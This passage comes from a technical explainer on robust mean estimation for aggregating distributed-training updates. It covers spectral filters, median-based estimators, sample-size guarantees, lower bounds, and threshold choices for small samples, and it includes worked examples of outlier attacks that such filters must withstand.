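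Step 5 is necessary because there are so many honest vectors that their small scores can add up to more than the outliers' few large ones, as happens when λ is 0.5. After step 5, at most εn honest vectors still have a score. By stability, deleting so few would change the honest mean square only slightly, so their scores add up to no more than about 2nδ²/ε. The scores that remain are the largest ones, and there are at least as many of them as there are outliers, so their total is at least the outliers' original total, which was more than 5nδ²/ε. The honest vectors therefore account for less than half of the remaining total. Since the probability of removal is proportional to the score, the filter removes fewer honest vectors than outliers in expectation.

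To follow this over many rounds, count the honest vectors that are missing plus the outliers that are still present. With n now standing for the original number of vectors, the count starts at no more than 2εn, and no round increases it in expectation. Since it cannot fall below zero, the probability that it ever exceeds three times its starting value is at most one third. So with probability at least two thirds, no more than 6εn honest vectors are ever missing. If the honest set is stable under deletions of that size, the certificate gives a final error of order δ. The filter must also stop eventually, because every round removes at least the vector with the highest score. (A version that lowers the weights of vectors instead of removing them gives the same guarantee without the element of chance.)

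At ε = 0.1 the limit of 6εn is 60% of the data, which shows how loose the constants are. The theorems hold for ε below some small, unspecified constant. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) report that a naive implementation of the original filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so they had to tune its cutoffs to the data.

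For Gaussian data, a filter can discard every vector beyond a cutoff along v. Only about one value in 16,000 from a bell curve lies more than four standard deviations from the mean. If one vector in 100 lies that far out along v, almost all of these are outliers, and the filter can discard the whole group. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the variance along v is too large, some cutoff exists beyond which at least two thirds of the vectors are outliers. Bounded covariance doesn't guarantee such thin tails, so the filter for that case removes vectors at random.

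### Finding a new direction in each round

The top eigenvector may be unrelated to the shift in the average. Lai and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. In the running example, an attacker could place 1% of the vectors at a distance of 1,000 along the first axis, half on each side, and another 9% together at a distance of 300 along the second axis. The first group leaves the average unchanged but raises the variance along the first axis to about 10,000. The second group moves the average by 27 and raises the variance along the second axis to about 7,400.

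The top eigenvector is the first axis, along which the harmful cluster looks ordinary, so the first round removes the 1% and almost none of the 9% that form the cluster. A filter that kept using the same direction would find no more outliers and return an average that is off by 27. Recomputing the covariance matrix makes the second axis the top eigenvector, and the next round removes the cluster.

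An adversary can continue in this way until the outliers are split evenly among 1,000 perpendicular directions. If each outlier is 1,000 from the honest mean, the variance along each of these directions is about 100, and the outliers move the average by 3.2. The filter may then need many rounds, which adds to its computing time.

### Guarantees and sample sizes

The filter needs enough vectors to make the honest set stable. The table gives the results from Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. "Bounded fourth moments" means that the average fourth power of a vector's position along any direction stays below a constant.

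| Honest vectors | Order of the error | Order of n | n for d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 100 million |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 32 million |
| Bounded covariance | √ε | d/ε | 10 million |

The logarithmic factors can make a real difference to the sample size. For bounded covariance, the theorem in Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2018 paper requires a sample size n of order (d/ε) log d, which is about 140 million in the running example.

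These numbers are large mainly because of sampling error. In each row, n is roughly the number of vectors at which √(d/n) falls to the level of the bias, so even the average of uncorrupted data would need about as many for the same accuracy. For Gaussian data, *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) gives the best possible error as ε + √(d/n), up to logarithms, so the filter is close to optimal in both bias and sampling error. However, a round of distributed training supplies far fewer vectors than the table lists.

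The first two rows assume a known honest covariance, which a linear transformation can turn into the identity. This is a strong assumption for model updates. If we know only an upper bound on the honest variance, we have to rely on the last row.

### The two papers of 2016

Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of removing vectors that lie far out along the top eigenvector to earlier work on learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted examples. In that setting, the method's error grew with the logarithm of d. In April 2016, two groups posted papers that applied related ideas to estimating the mean.

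The paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues contains two algorithms. One is the filter, and the other searches for weights, one for each vector and none above 1/((1 − ε)n), under which the weighted covariance is close to that of honest data. By a weighted form of the certificate, any such weights give a good weighted average. If the current weights leave too much variance along some direction, that direction yields a linear inequality that the current weights violate but the ideal weights satisfy. The ideal weights are equal for all surviving honest vectors and zero for the outliers. The ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems, uses a series of these inequalities to narrow the search for acceptable weights. It runs in polynomial time but is too slow for practical use.

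The first analysis of the filter required many more vectors than the convex program did. The 2018 paper removed this disadvantage by using a weaker condition on the honest vectors' tails, which reduced the number of vectors required to d/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

Lai and colleagues split the space by variance instead of relying on any single eigenvector. Once their first step has dealt with the vectors far from the coordinate-wise median, every remaining outlier is within a constant times √d of the centre, so the outliers can add at most order εd to the total variance. That is too little to raise the variance by much more than ε in over half of the d directions. The algorithm therefore uses the plain average in the half of the space with the smallest variances and repeats the procedure in the other half. When only one dimension is left, it takes the median.

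A million dimensions require 20 halvings. Each adds an error of similar size in a direction perpendicular to the others, so the total is about √20, or 4.5, times the error of one step. This explains the √log d factor in their result. For Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions, the error is of order ε√log d. That is far below the coordinate-wise median's ε√d, but unlike the filter's error, it still grows with the dimension.

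### Experiments on synthetic and genetic data

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared the filter with five other mean estimators in a 2018 paper, first presented in 2017. The honest vectors were Gaussian with unit variance, ε was 0.1, and d ran from 100 to 400 in steps of 50. Each test used 1,000d vectors, so the largest used 400,000. The outliers came from a mixture of two distributions with independent two-valued entries, and one of these distributions had a couple of large entries. They scored each estimator by how much its error exceeded that of the average of the honest vectors alone.

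The additional error grew with d for the plain average, for the geometric median, for simple pruning of distant vectors and for RANSAC, a method based on random subsamples. It stayed much smaller for Lai and colleagues' algorithm, and close to zero for the filter. The paper reports the same pattern for the other nontrivial noise distributions tested. The experiments did not include the coordinate-wise median, and the outliers were not tailored to the filter. The number of vectors was also large relative to d, with √(d/n) only 0.03 throughout.

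A second test used a similar filter to estimate covariance matrices by examining fourth moments instead of variances. ε was 0.05, d ran from 10 to 100, and there were 200 vectors per dimension. In the higher dimensions, the filter's additional error was about 0.0001, measured in a distance that rescales every direction to unit variance. Lai and colleagues' method had an additional error between 0.1 and 2, and the remaining methods did worse.

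The genetic data came from a study of 1,387 Europeans. Plotting each person along the two directions of largest variance gives a picture resembling a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial outliers, which ruined the picture. The covariance filter largely restored it. Pruning failed. Of the other methods, only Lai and colleagues' gave a meaningful result, though its map was somewhat more distorted than the filter's.

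The filter also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey. A filter treats a small honest group that differs from the majority the same way as a small group of outliers, so it could also remove training workers whose data is unusual.

### Whether a fast algorithm can reach order ε

For Gaussian data under strong contamination, the filter's error exceeds the smallest achievable bias by a factor of order √log(1/ε). The gap matters little in practice, but theorists ask whether any fast algorithm can avoid it.

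In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) answered that question for a broad class of methods called statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function and receives its average over the population, to within some tolerance, but has no access to individual vectors. Filters, other spectral methods and many forms of iterative optimisation can work this way.

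The hard cases in the proof are populations that look perfectly Gaussian in every direction except one hidden direction, along which the honest vectors have a shifted mean. The adversary changes a fraction ε of the distribution so that its first m moments along that direction, the averages of x, x² and so on up to x^m, equal those of an unshifted Gaussian. A filter relies on the mean and the variance, so it cannot detect the change once the first two moments match. Any algorithm that uses moments has to estimate those of degree m + 1, and there are about d^(m+1) of them. Trying directions at random does not help, since the data look almost exactly Gaussian along nearly all of them.

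As ε shrinks, the adversary can match more moments. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that any statistical-query algorithm with error of order ε has complexity at least d raised to a power of order (log(1/ε))^(1/4). They also give an algorithm that reaches this error by filtering on higher moments, and its complexity is d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε). This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but impractical for long vectors. For vectors with a million entries, a full table of third moments would contain 10¹⁸ numbers.

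The barrier depends on the adversary being able to delete points. If the adversary can only add outliers and ε = 0.1, a shift of more than about 0.105 pushes the variance above 1, by the formula at the start of this section. Deleting points from both tails lowers the variance, so a larger shift can stay hidden. Under Huber's model, which only allows added outliers, Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2017 algorithm achieves error of order ε in polynomial time, within a factor of √2 of the optimum when only the mean is unknown. As Diakonikolas and Kane outline it, the algorithm filters as long as many eigenvalues exceed 1 by order ε. Once only a few such eigenvalues remain, it searches their directions exhaustively and uses the plain average in all the others.

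*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) later extended the evidence for the barrier to sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family of convex programs. These algorithms need either nearly d^(k/2) vectors or more than polynomial time to improve on ε√log(1/ε) by a factor of order k², although order d vectors contain enough information for this improvement.

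Getting a small error takes many more vectors when the covariance of the honest vectors is unknown. The same paper shows that, for Gaussian vectors with bounded but unknown covariance, getting the error below a certain multiple of √ε takes nearly d² vectors, or 10¹² in the running example. This fits an earlier result of Lai and colleagues, who reduced the error for such data from √ε to ε^(3/4), apart from the factor of √log d, using on the order of d²/ε² vectors, up to logarithms.

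*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) proved similar limits for every test that compares a low-degree polynomial of the data with a threshold. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) presents evidence of a barrier even in a milder model of corruption, where enough data could reduce the error to zero.

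None of these results covers every possible algorithm, and limits of this kind have been wrong before. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recovering a hidden signal from a noisy four-dimensional array with p entries along each side. The statistical-query bound for this problem is at least p³ samples, but spectral methods succeed with about p². The hidden-direction problem also has an exception. If the distribution along the hidden direction takes only discrete values, a lattice-based algorithm finds the direction with order d vectors. The algorithm fails when those values contain even a little noise, so it does not undermine the bounds for realistic data.

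Stronger evidence would be a proof that a fast algorithm for robust mean estimation would also solve a problem that researchers believe to be hard. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls one such problem, finding a planted clique in a random network, perhaps the "gold standard" for such arguments. Diakonikolas and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had found such a proof, and that the usual cryptographic assumption about lattices did not seem to be the right starting point.

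## How much a filter gains for a given number of vectors

In the running example, the guarantees for spectral filters require 10 million to 100 million vectors, while a round of distributed training may provide a hundred. A filter can still run on a hundred vectors, but its advantage over the coordinate-wise median is then much smaller than the dimension-free guarantees imply, and that advantage depends far more on the number of vectors n than on the dimension d.

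### The top eigenvalue of a small sample

The limit on a filter's bias scales with the square root of the top eigenvalue of the honest vectors' sample covariance matrix. In the running example, the population has variance 1 in every direction, but this eigenvalue is much larger than 1 when the sample is small.

If 100 honest vectors each lie about 1,000 from the mean, each one contributes 1,000²/100 = 10,000 to the sample variance along the line from the mean to that vector. The sample variance is therefore at least about 10,000 in a hundred different directions, although the population variance in each is 1.

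For n Gaussian vectors with d entries each and unit variance, the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance is about (1 + √(d/n))². *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) proves that it stays below (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)² except with probability 3exp(−t²/8), for t of at least 5 and d up to 16 times n. When d is a million, the approximate value is 10,201 for 100 vectors, 121 for 10,000 and 1.21 for 100 million. A filter's threshold has to allow for this much variance, because a filter with a threshold near 1 would keep discarding uncorrupted vectors.

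Outliers that shift the average by s add about s²/ε to the variance along the shift. They can escape the filter as long as this stays below the honest top eigenvalue, which allows a shift of up to about

√ε · (1 + √(d/n)).

When the filter removes honest vectors by mistake, the average can move by an amount of the same order. The filter's bias therefore depends on d unless n is much larger than d.

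An attacker can reach this limit. Suppose 10 of 100 vectors are identical outliers with 0.32 in every entry. They lie 320 from the honest mean and shift the average by 32. The variance in their direction is about 10,200, the same as the top eigenvalue of the honest vectors' covariance, so it does not trigger the filter. The coordinate-wise median shifts by 140 under the same attack.

These outliers are easy to find by other means because they are duplicates and much shorter than the honest vectors. If the attacker disguises them by adding the same noise that honest vectors have, the filter detects them at a smaller displacement. A standard result on random matrices implies that a common displacement is then detectable once it adds more than about √(d/n) to the variance. Here √(d/n) is 100, which limits the shift to about 3. The shift of 32 is therefore a worst case for a filter that checks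 only the top eigenvalue.

### Comparing the errors at three sample sizes

The table below is calculated from the bounds for d = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 and Gaussian honest vectors, and omits logarithmic factors. The filter's bias is √ε(1 + √(d/n)) with the leading constant set to 1. The proofs do not specify that constant, and it may well be larger. The median's bias is 0.14√d, which includes its constant. For the last column, each total error is the square root of the sum of the squared sampling error and the squared bias, and the median's sampling error is 25% above the figure shown.

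| n | Sampling error √(d/n) | Filter's bias | Median's bias | Median's total error ÷ filter's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 140 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.5 | 140 | 13 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 140 | 390 |

With 100 vectors, the filter's total error is about 105 and the median's is about 188. Someone who knew which ten vectors were outliers and averaged the other 90 would also have an error of about 105, so a better filter could reduce the error very little.

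Published guarantees usually omit a bias that grows with √(d/n), because this bias is never larger than the sampling error. For honest vectors with unknown covariance, *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) gives a total error of order √(total population variance/n) + √(ε · top population eigenvalue), plus a small term for the probability of failure. In the running example, this becomes √(d/n) + √ε. The extra bias of √ε · √(d/n) is about a third of the first term, so the constant covers it.

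Other guarantees have logarithmic factors that make them useless for comparing estimators at small n. Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*, improve on Lai and colleagues' method of splitting the space, but their bound on the squared error multiplies both the sampling term and the bias term by log d. For vectors with a million entries, this multiplies the bound on the unsquared error by 3.7, to about 370 at n = 100, which is more than the median's calculated error. Bateni and colleagues believe that the factor on the bias term comes from their proof and not from the estimator.

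A guarantee may also not apply to very small samples. The method that Oliveira and colleagues analyse limits every vector's weight so that the weights can exclude up to k vectors entirely. Here k is slightly more than the sum of εn and log(3/q), each rounded up, where q is the permitted probability of failure. The guarantee requires k to be less than a third of n. With ε = 0.1 and q = 1%, k is at least 17 for 100 vectors. For 30 vectors it is at least 10, which is already a third of n, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

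### The ε√n rule

A short calculation explains the last column of the table. Every estimator has a sampling error of about √(d/n), and the median adds a bias of about ε√d. Dividing the median's total by the sampling error alone gives

(√(d/n) + ε√d) / √(d/n) = 1 + ε√n.

The dimension cancels, so for 100 vectors and ε = 0.1 the limit is 2, whether the vectors have a million entries or a trillion. The limit applies to every robust method, including the Tukey median, because no estimator can reduce the sampling error by more than a constant factor. Using more vectors raises the limit.

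The median's bias equals the sampling error at about n = 1/ε², which is 100 vectors if 10% of them may be corrupted and 10,000 if 1% may be. In a system with 1,000 workers, of which 10 may be malicious, ε√n is about 0.3, so replacing the median with a filter would at most modestly reduce the error in a single round.

The gain stops growing once the sampling error is smaller than the filter's smallest bias. For a filter whose bias falls to order ε, ignoring logarithms, this happens at about n = d/ε², and the gain levels off at about √d. If the only assumption is bounded covariance, the bias is of order √ε and the limit is about √(εd). In the running example, these limits are 1,000 and 316.

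Training can make the difference larger than a single round suggests. Sampling errors in different rounds are largely independent, so they partly cancel, but an attacker can push in the same direction every time. Over many rounds the biases alone matter more. While n is much smaller than d, their ratio is

ε√d / (√ε · √(d/n)) = √(εn),

the square root of the number of outliers. For ten outliers this is 3.2, or 4.4 with the median's constant included, again whatever d is. Larger batches do not change either ratio, because averaging over more examples shrinks the sampling error and both biases by the same factor.

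The assumption of Gaussian entries favours the median. In the skewed example with nonzero values of 3.18, the median's error was 350, a little over three times the filter's total of about 105 with 100 vectors. Someone with 100 updates and strongly skewed entries therefore has more reason to use a filter than the table suggests, though part of the gain comes from correcting an error that the median makes even without an attacker.

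### Using the effective rank instead of d

So far every entry has had the same variance. If the variances differ, the effective rank r replaces d. When the honest vectors are scaled so that the top eigenvalue of their covariance is 1, their total variance is r, the sampling error is √(r/n), and the median's bias is 0.14√r.

In terms of the effective rank r, the filter's guarantee becomes √(r/n) + √ε. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) states it in this form, with an additional small term for the probability of failure. The sample's top eigenvalue is of order (1 + √(r/n))², so a small sample inflates it less when r is small. For Gaussian data, the best possible estimator reaches an error of order ε with r/ε² vectors, according to *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions* (2023). At ε = 0.1, this is 25,000 vectors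 when r is 250 and 100 million when r is a million.

The next table repeats the calculation of the median's total error divided by the filter's, with the same constants as before.

| Effective rank r | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 12 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 13 | 390 |

The first column hardly changes, because the ε√n rule doesn't depend on d or r. Anyone with only a hundred updates can therefore skip measuring the effective rank. With 10,000 updates, it matters whether r is in the hundreds or the tens of thousands, but a more precise value makes little difference.

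### Measured concentration of gradient noise

The effective rank of a real update is difficult to measure because a sample of n vectors varies in at most n − 1 directions. The sample's total variance is therefore at most n − 1 times its top eigenvalue, so the measured effective rank cannot exceed n − 1. In the running example, 100 vectors would have a total variance of about 990,000 and a top eigenvalue of 10,201. Their ratio gives an effective rank of 97, but the true value is a million.

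*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives an example of this difficulty. It measured gradients in three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 samples per model. The gradients seem to be with respect to the models' internal activations, not their parameters. About 96 to 107 directions accounted for 95% of their variance. Data with equal variance in a very large number of directions would have needed about 190, so the gradients show some concentration. But the leading directions differed between two halves of the sample, and the paper warns against treating the counts as properties of the population.

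*When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) measured parameter gradients in larger matrices. It studies Muon, a weight-matrix optimiser whose advantage over ordinary gradient descent should grow when gradient noise concentrates in few directions. The paper compared gradients from independent batches of data at fixed checkpoints. Their variation is close to that between honest workers whose data come from the same source. For each weight matrix, the paper reports the number of rows divided by the effective number of row directions.

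In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, this concentration was at most 1.82, so the noise was spread fairly evenly. It reached nearly 30 in a language model with 130 million parameters and over 70 in one with 1.34 billion. In Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the matrices that compute attention queries, keys and values had a median concentration of 16.4 halfway through training and 17.3 at the end. These matrices have 4,096 rows, so the noise effectively occupied about 250 row directions halfway through training and about 237 at the end. Some other types of matrix in the language models had concentrations of 1 to 3.

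The figure of 250 differs from the effective rank of an update in two ways. It is the squared sum of the standard deviations divided by the sum of their squares, which is never smaller than the total variance divided by the top eigenvalue. More importantly, it combines all the columns of a matrix and counts only directions among the rows. If the noise varied independently across columns, each column would add its own directions. One of Pythia's query, key and value matrices has about 50 million entries, and a concentration of 16.4 shows only that the effective rank of its noise is at most about 3 million, though it could be far lower.

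There are signs that the noise in model updates is stronger in some directions than in others. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) examined successive updates of a 51-million-parameter language model, about ten at a time. If the noise had been equally strong in all directions, the eigenvalues of each group would have been almost identical, with a relative spread of 0.001. The observed spread was 229 to 576 times larger. However, these updates came from different times in a single run and were rescaled by the optimiser Adam, so the result may not apply to a server that compares updates from different workers in the same round.

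*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Gur-Ari and colleagues that gradients soon lie mostly in a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes to distinguish. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) discusses a related quantity, the effective rank of a model's curvature. It says that the evidence for a value far below d is indirect and that calculating the rank takes a lot of computation.

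The row with r = 1,000,000 in the last table is therefore a plausible upper end for a large matrix, and the row with r = 250 is possible but unproven. A server operator could narrow this range with trusted data. *Spectral Lens* (2026) computes one gradient per held-out text sequence for a chosen weight matrix. The operator could compute gradients of this kind, find the top eigenvector on one half of them, and measure the variance along it on the other half. Using the same few vectors for both steps would inflate the measured variance. Dividing the total variance by the measured variance gives an estimate of r that tends to be too high, because the direction found may not be the true top eigenvector.

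### When the mean is sparse

Sparsity in the mean can reduce the number of vectors needed more sharply. A mean is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Unlike low effective rank, which describes the noise, sparsity restricts only the mean, so the noise can still affect every entry.

If the mean has only ten nonzero entries out of a million, an estimator can set all but the ten largest entries of its estimate to zero, which removes most of the sampling error. The remaining error lies along directions with few nonzero entries, and the filter only has to check the variance along those directions. The number of vectors needed to estimate these variances reliably grows with the logarithm of d, so a moderate sample is enough. Outliers that shift the mean along a sparse direction then stand out against a variance near 1 rather than near 10,000.

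Finding the sparse direction with the largest variance is NP-hard. The ordinary top eigenvector is usually not sparse, with a million nonzero entries. The standard method solves a convex program instead, but existing solvers take at least on the order of d⁴ steps, or 10²⁴ when d is a million.

Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, reduce this to about d² steps when k is very small compared with d. Their algorithm treats the entries as points in a network and links those that are strongly correlated. A sparse direction with high variance must involve a group of entries only a few links apart, so the algorithm only has to search small neighbourhoods. It either certifies that no k-sparse direction has a variance above a set limit or returns a slightly looser kind of direction with at least half that variance, which the filter then uses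 to score the vectors. A variant detects strong correlations without computing all d² of them and takes about d^1.72 steps, but needs more vectors.

The numbers of vectors below leave out constants and use k = 10, d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1.

| Honest vectors | Order of the error | Order of n, sparse mean | n, sparse mean | n, any mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, unit variance | ε, up to logarithms | k² log d/ε² | 140,000 | 100 million |
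| Bounded covariance, bounded fourth moments in each entry | √ε | k⁴ log d/ε | 1.4 million | 10 million |

Earlier papers claimed the first result for all sub-Gaussian data, but Iakovidis and Pensia point out that those proofs misapplied an inequality and established the result only for Gaussian data. Their own proof covers all sub-Gaussian data. They also note a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the k² in the first row.

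The savings disappear as k grows. Ignoring constants, the first bound exceeds the bound for an arbitrary mean once k passes about 270, and the second once k passes about 16.

Sparsity helps the coordinate-wise median too. If a server computes the median and keeps only the k largest entries, the bias is of order ε√k, since the other entries no longer contribute. For ten entries the bias is about 0.44, three times the smallest achievable, and reaching it takes about 1,400 vectors, up to a constant. The sparse filter therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many vectors to reduce the bias by a factor of at most about three.

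Few model updates have a mean this sparse. Iakovidis and Pensia show that their estimator also works for other means, with an error comparable to the error of the best k-sparse approximation plus the usual estimation error. If a mean with a million entries is spread evenly across them, its ten largest entries contain a hundred-thousandth of its squared length, and the estimator loses almost all of the signal. The method suits problems in which a few unknown entries matter, such as finding the few genes whose activity a treatment changes.

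## Choosing the scores, the threshold and the stopping rule

Running a filter requires deciding how to score vectors, how to remove them and when to stop. The proofs determine these choices only up to constants. In small samples, a poor choice can give the filter several times the error of the plain average.

### How to remove vectors

Suppose four vectors have scores of 100, 50, 10 and 1. A fixed cut at 20 removes the first two. Random removal deletes the vectors with probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. Down-weighting multiplies their weights by 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so the last three still count towards the average.

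A fixed cut can remove a large group of outliers in one round while removing very few honest vectors, but setting it requires an estimate of how many honest vectors lie beyond it. Diakonikolas and colleagues derived that number from the tail of a bell curve and found in their 2018 experiments that its constants had to change with the dimension. Their program therefore moves the cut up or down until it discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the vectors, which they say improved accuracy drastically. They also measure distances along the top eigenvector from the median position rather than the average, which outliers shift. In the running example, this raises the scores of the outliers made of ones from 810,000 to about 1,000,000 and lowers those of honest vectors from 10,000 to about 1.

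A simpler rule removes the same fraction of the vectors in each round, however high or low the scores are. It needs no assumption about tails, but when few outliers lie along the current direction, it removes honest vectors to reach that fraction.

Random removal requires only bounded covariance. The filter can make a separate draw for each vector, or it can draw one cutoff between zero and the highest score and remove everything above it, as *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) does. Each vector's chance of removal is the same either way, but with a shared cutoff, one unlucky draw can remove many vectors at once. In the example, a cutoff below 1 would delete all four. Iakovidis and Pensia state that with separate draws, the filter loses at most three honest vectors for every original outlier, with probability at least two thirds. For 100 vectors with ten outliers, that allows the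 filter to lose 30 honest vectors, and up to one run in three may lose more. Two runs on the same data can also give different answers, which makes a training run hard to reproduce.

Down-weighting replaces each random deletion with its expected effect, so it gives the same answer every time. The honest vectors lose no more weight in total than the outliers do, so at most 2εn weights can fall to zero. Since each round reduces at least one weight to zero, the number of rounds is at most of order εn, as *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) points out. With 100 vectors and ε = 0.1, that is at most 20 rounds. Down-weighting therefore suits small samples, where every honest vector matters and a few extra rounds take little computation. A fixed cut makes more sense when there are many vectors and their tails are well understood.

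### Scoring along one direction or many

The basic filter scores vectors along the top eigenvector only, so it can overlook outliers in other directions until a later round. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, proposed a score that covers all directions at once. For a vector x, with m the current average and Σ the current covariance matrix, it is

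score(x) = (x − m)ᵀ U (x − m), where U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ).

The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of Σ and replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^(αλ). Dividing by the trace, the sum of the new eigenvalues, makes them add up to 1. The score is therefore a weighted average of the squared positions along all the eigenvectors, with more weight on directions with more variance.

α controls how heavily the score weights the directions of largest variance. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared distance from the average divided by d. As α grows without limit, only the top eigenvector counts. For values in between, U maximises α times the variance it captures plus its quantum entropy, which measures how evenly U spreads its weight over directions.

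Suppose we have 1,000 vectors with ten entries each, of which 900 are inliers with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Ten outliers lie at 30 on the first axis and ten at −30. Ten more lie at 28 on the second axis and ten at −28. The remaining sixty all lie at 16 on the third axis, and only these shift the average, by 0.96. The variances along the three axes are 18.9, 16.6 and 15.3. The table gives the scores with α = 4, after dividing Σ by its top eigenvalue as Dong and colleagues do in their experiments.

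| Vectors | Number | Score along the top eigenvector | Quantum entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (average) | 900 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Outliers on the first axis | 20 | 900 | 402 |
| Outliers on the second axis | 20 | 0 | 215 |
| Outliers on the third axis | 60 | 0 | 48 |

The top eigenvector is the first axis, so the 60 harmful outliers score lower than a typical honest vector. Removing the 100 highest-scoring vectors would delete 20 outliers and 80 honest vectors, which would increase the bias. With the quantum entropy score, the 100 highest-scoring vectors are exactly the 100 outliers.

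Dong and colleagues tested the score on synthetic vectors with 128 entries each, where a fifth of the vectors were outliers lying along several perpendicular axes. They measured how often a random outlier scored higher than a random inlier. The score's advantage over scoring by the top eigenvector grew with the number of axes. They also tested it on text, with Wikipedia paragraphs hidden among words from a Sherlock Holmes novel, and on photographs with artificial dead pixels. α = 4 worked well in all three tests.

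A value of α = 4 may be too small for very long vectors. With a million directions, it gives the top one at most 55 times the weight of an ordinary one, which is a tiny share of the total. Very distant outliers would still stand out, but a cluster only 10 from the honest mean would not. That cluster's direction would need an α of about 15 to have as much weight as all the others combined.

### A threshold for small samples

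A filter can stop at the right moment only if its threshold exceeds the top eigenvalue of honest data. A widely used program by Diakonikolas and colleagues sets the threshold at 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 for ε = 0.1. But the top eigenvalue for 500 honest Gaussian vectors with 500 entries is about 4, so the filter keeps removing honest vectors until almost none are left. For n honest vectors with d entries, the top eigenvalue is about (1 + √(d/n))², so a threshold of 1.69 is high enough only when there are at least about 11 times as many vectors as entries.

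Anderson and Phillips replaced it with their bound on the top eigenvalue of the honest data's sample covariance, (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)², where the t/√n term allows for chance. They set t = 10, which for d = 500 gives a threshold of 6.0 when n = 500 and 10.8 when n = 200. The table shows their mean errors over five runs on Gaussian data with 10% outliers. The last row gives the calculated error of averaging only the honest vectors.

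| Estimator | Error, n = 500, d = 500 | Error, n = 200, d = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter, old threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy filter, old threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy filter, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| ℓp minimisation, old limit | 1.62 | 5.62 |
| ℓp minimisation, corrected limit | 1.17 | 1.67 |
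| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 |
| Lai and colleagues' method | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Honest vectors only | 1.05 | 1.67 |

The old filter's error of 13.49 is roughly what averaging two or three vectors would give, so the filter discarded almost all the vectors. The corrected filter's error is within about 2% of the error calculated for the honest vectors alone. ℓp minimisation, which chooses weights by solving a series of convex programs, also improves once its limit on the top eigenvalue allows for the sample size.

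Anderson and Phillips found the same pattern for several arrangements of outliers in further tests, which used 20 to 5,020 vectors with 20 to 1,020 entries each. The corrected filters nearly matched the average of the honest vectors. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean generally did about as badly as the plain average, or worse. When the adversary deleted honest vectors instead of adding outliers, no method beat the plain average.

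These attacks were not tuned to the threshold. For n = d = 500, a tight cluster that stays just below 6.0 could move the average by about 0.7 without triggering the filter. That shift is still smaller than the sampling error of 1.05.

Anderson and Phillips state their formula only for d up to 16n, which would exclude most model updates. This restriction comes from how their proof handles the unknown mean, and it is unnecessary. Subtracting the sample average instead of the true mean can only lower the measured variance, so the standard bound for a known mean applies at any d. For the running example with 100 vectors, this bound gives a threshold of 10,404, just above the typical honest value of 10,201.

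The filter has to recalculate the threshold after each round from the number of vectors that remain. Suppose it correctly removes ten outliers from those 100 vectors. The top eigenvalue of the 90 honest vectors is about 11,300, because the sample is smaller. A filter that kept the threshold at 10,404 would then remove honest vectors, and each removal would raise the top eigenvalue further. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) also uses a stopping limit that depends on both n and d, in a filter designed for samples with no more vectors than each vector has entries.

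### Tests on language-model embeddings

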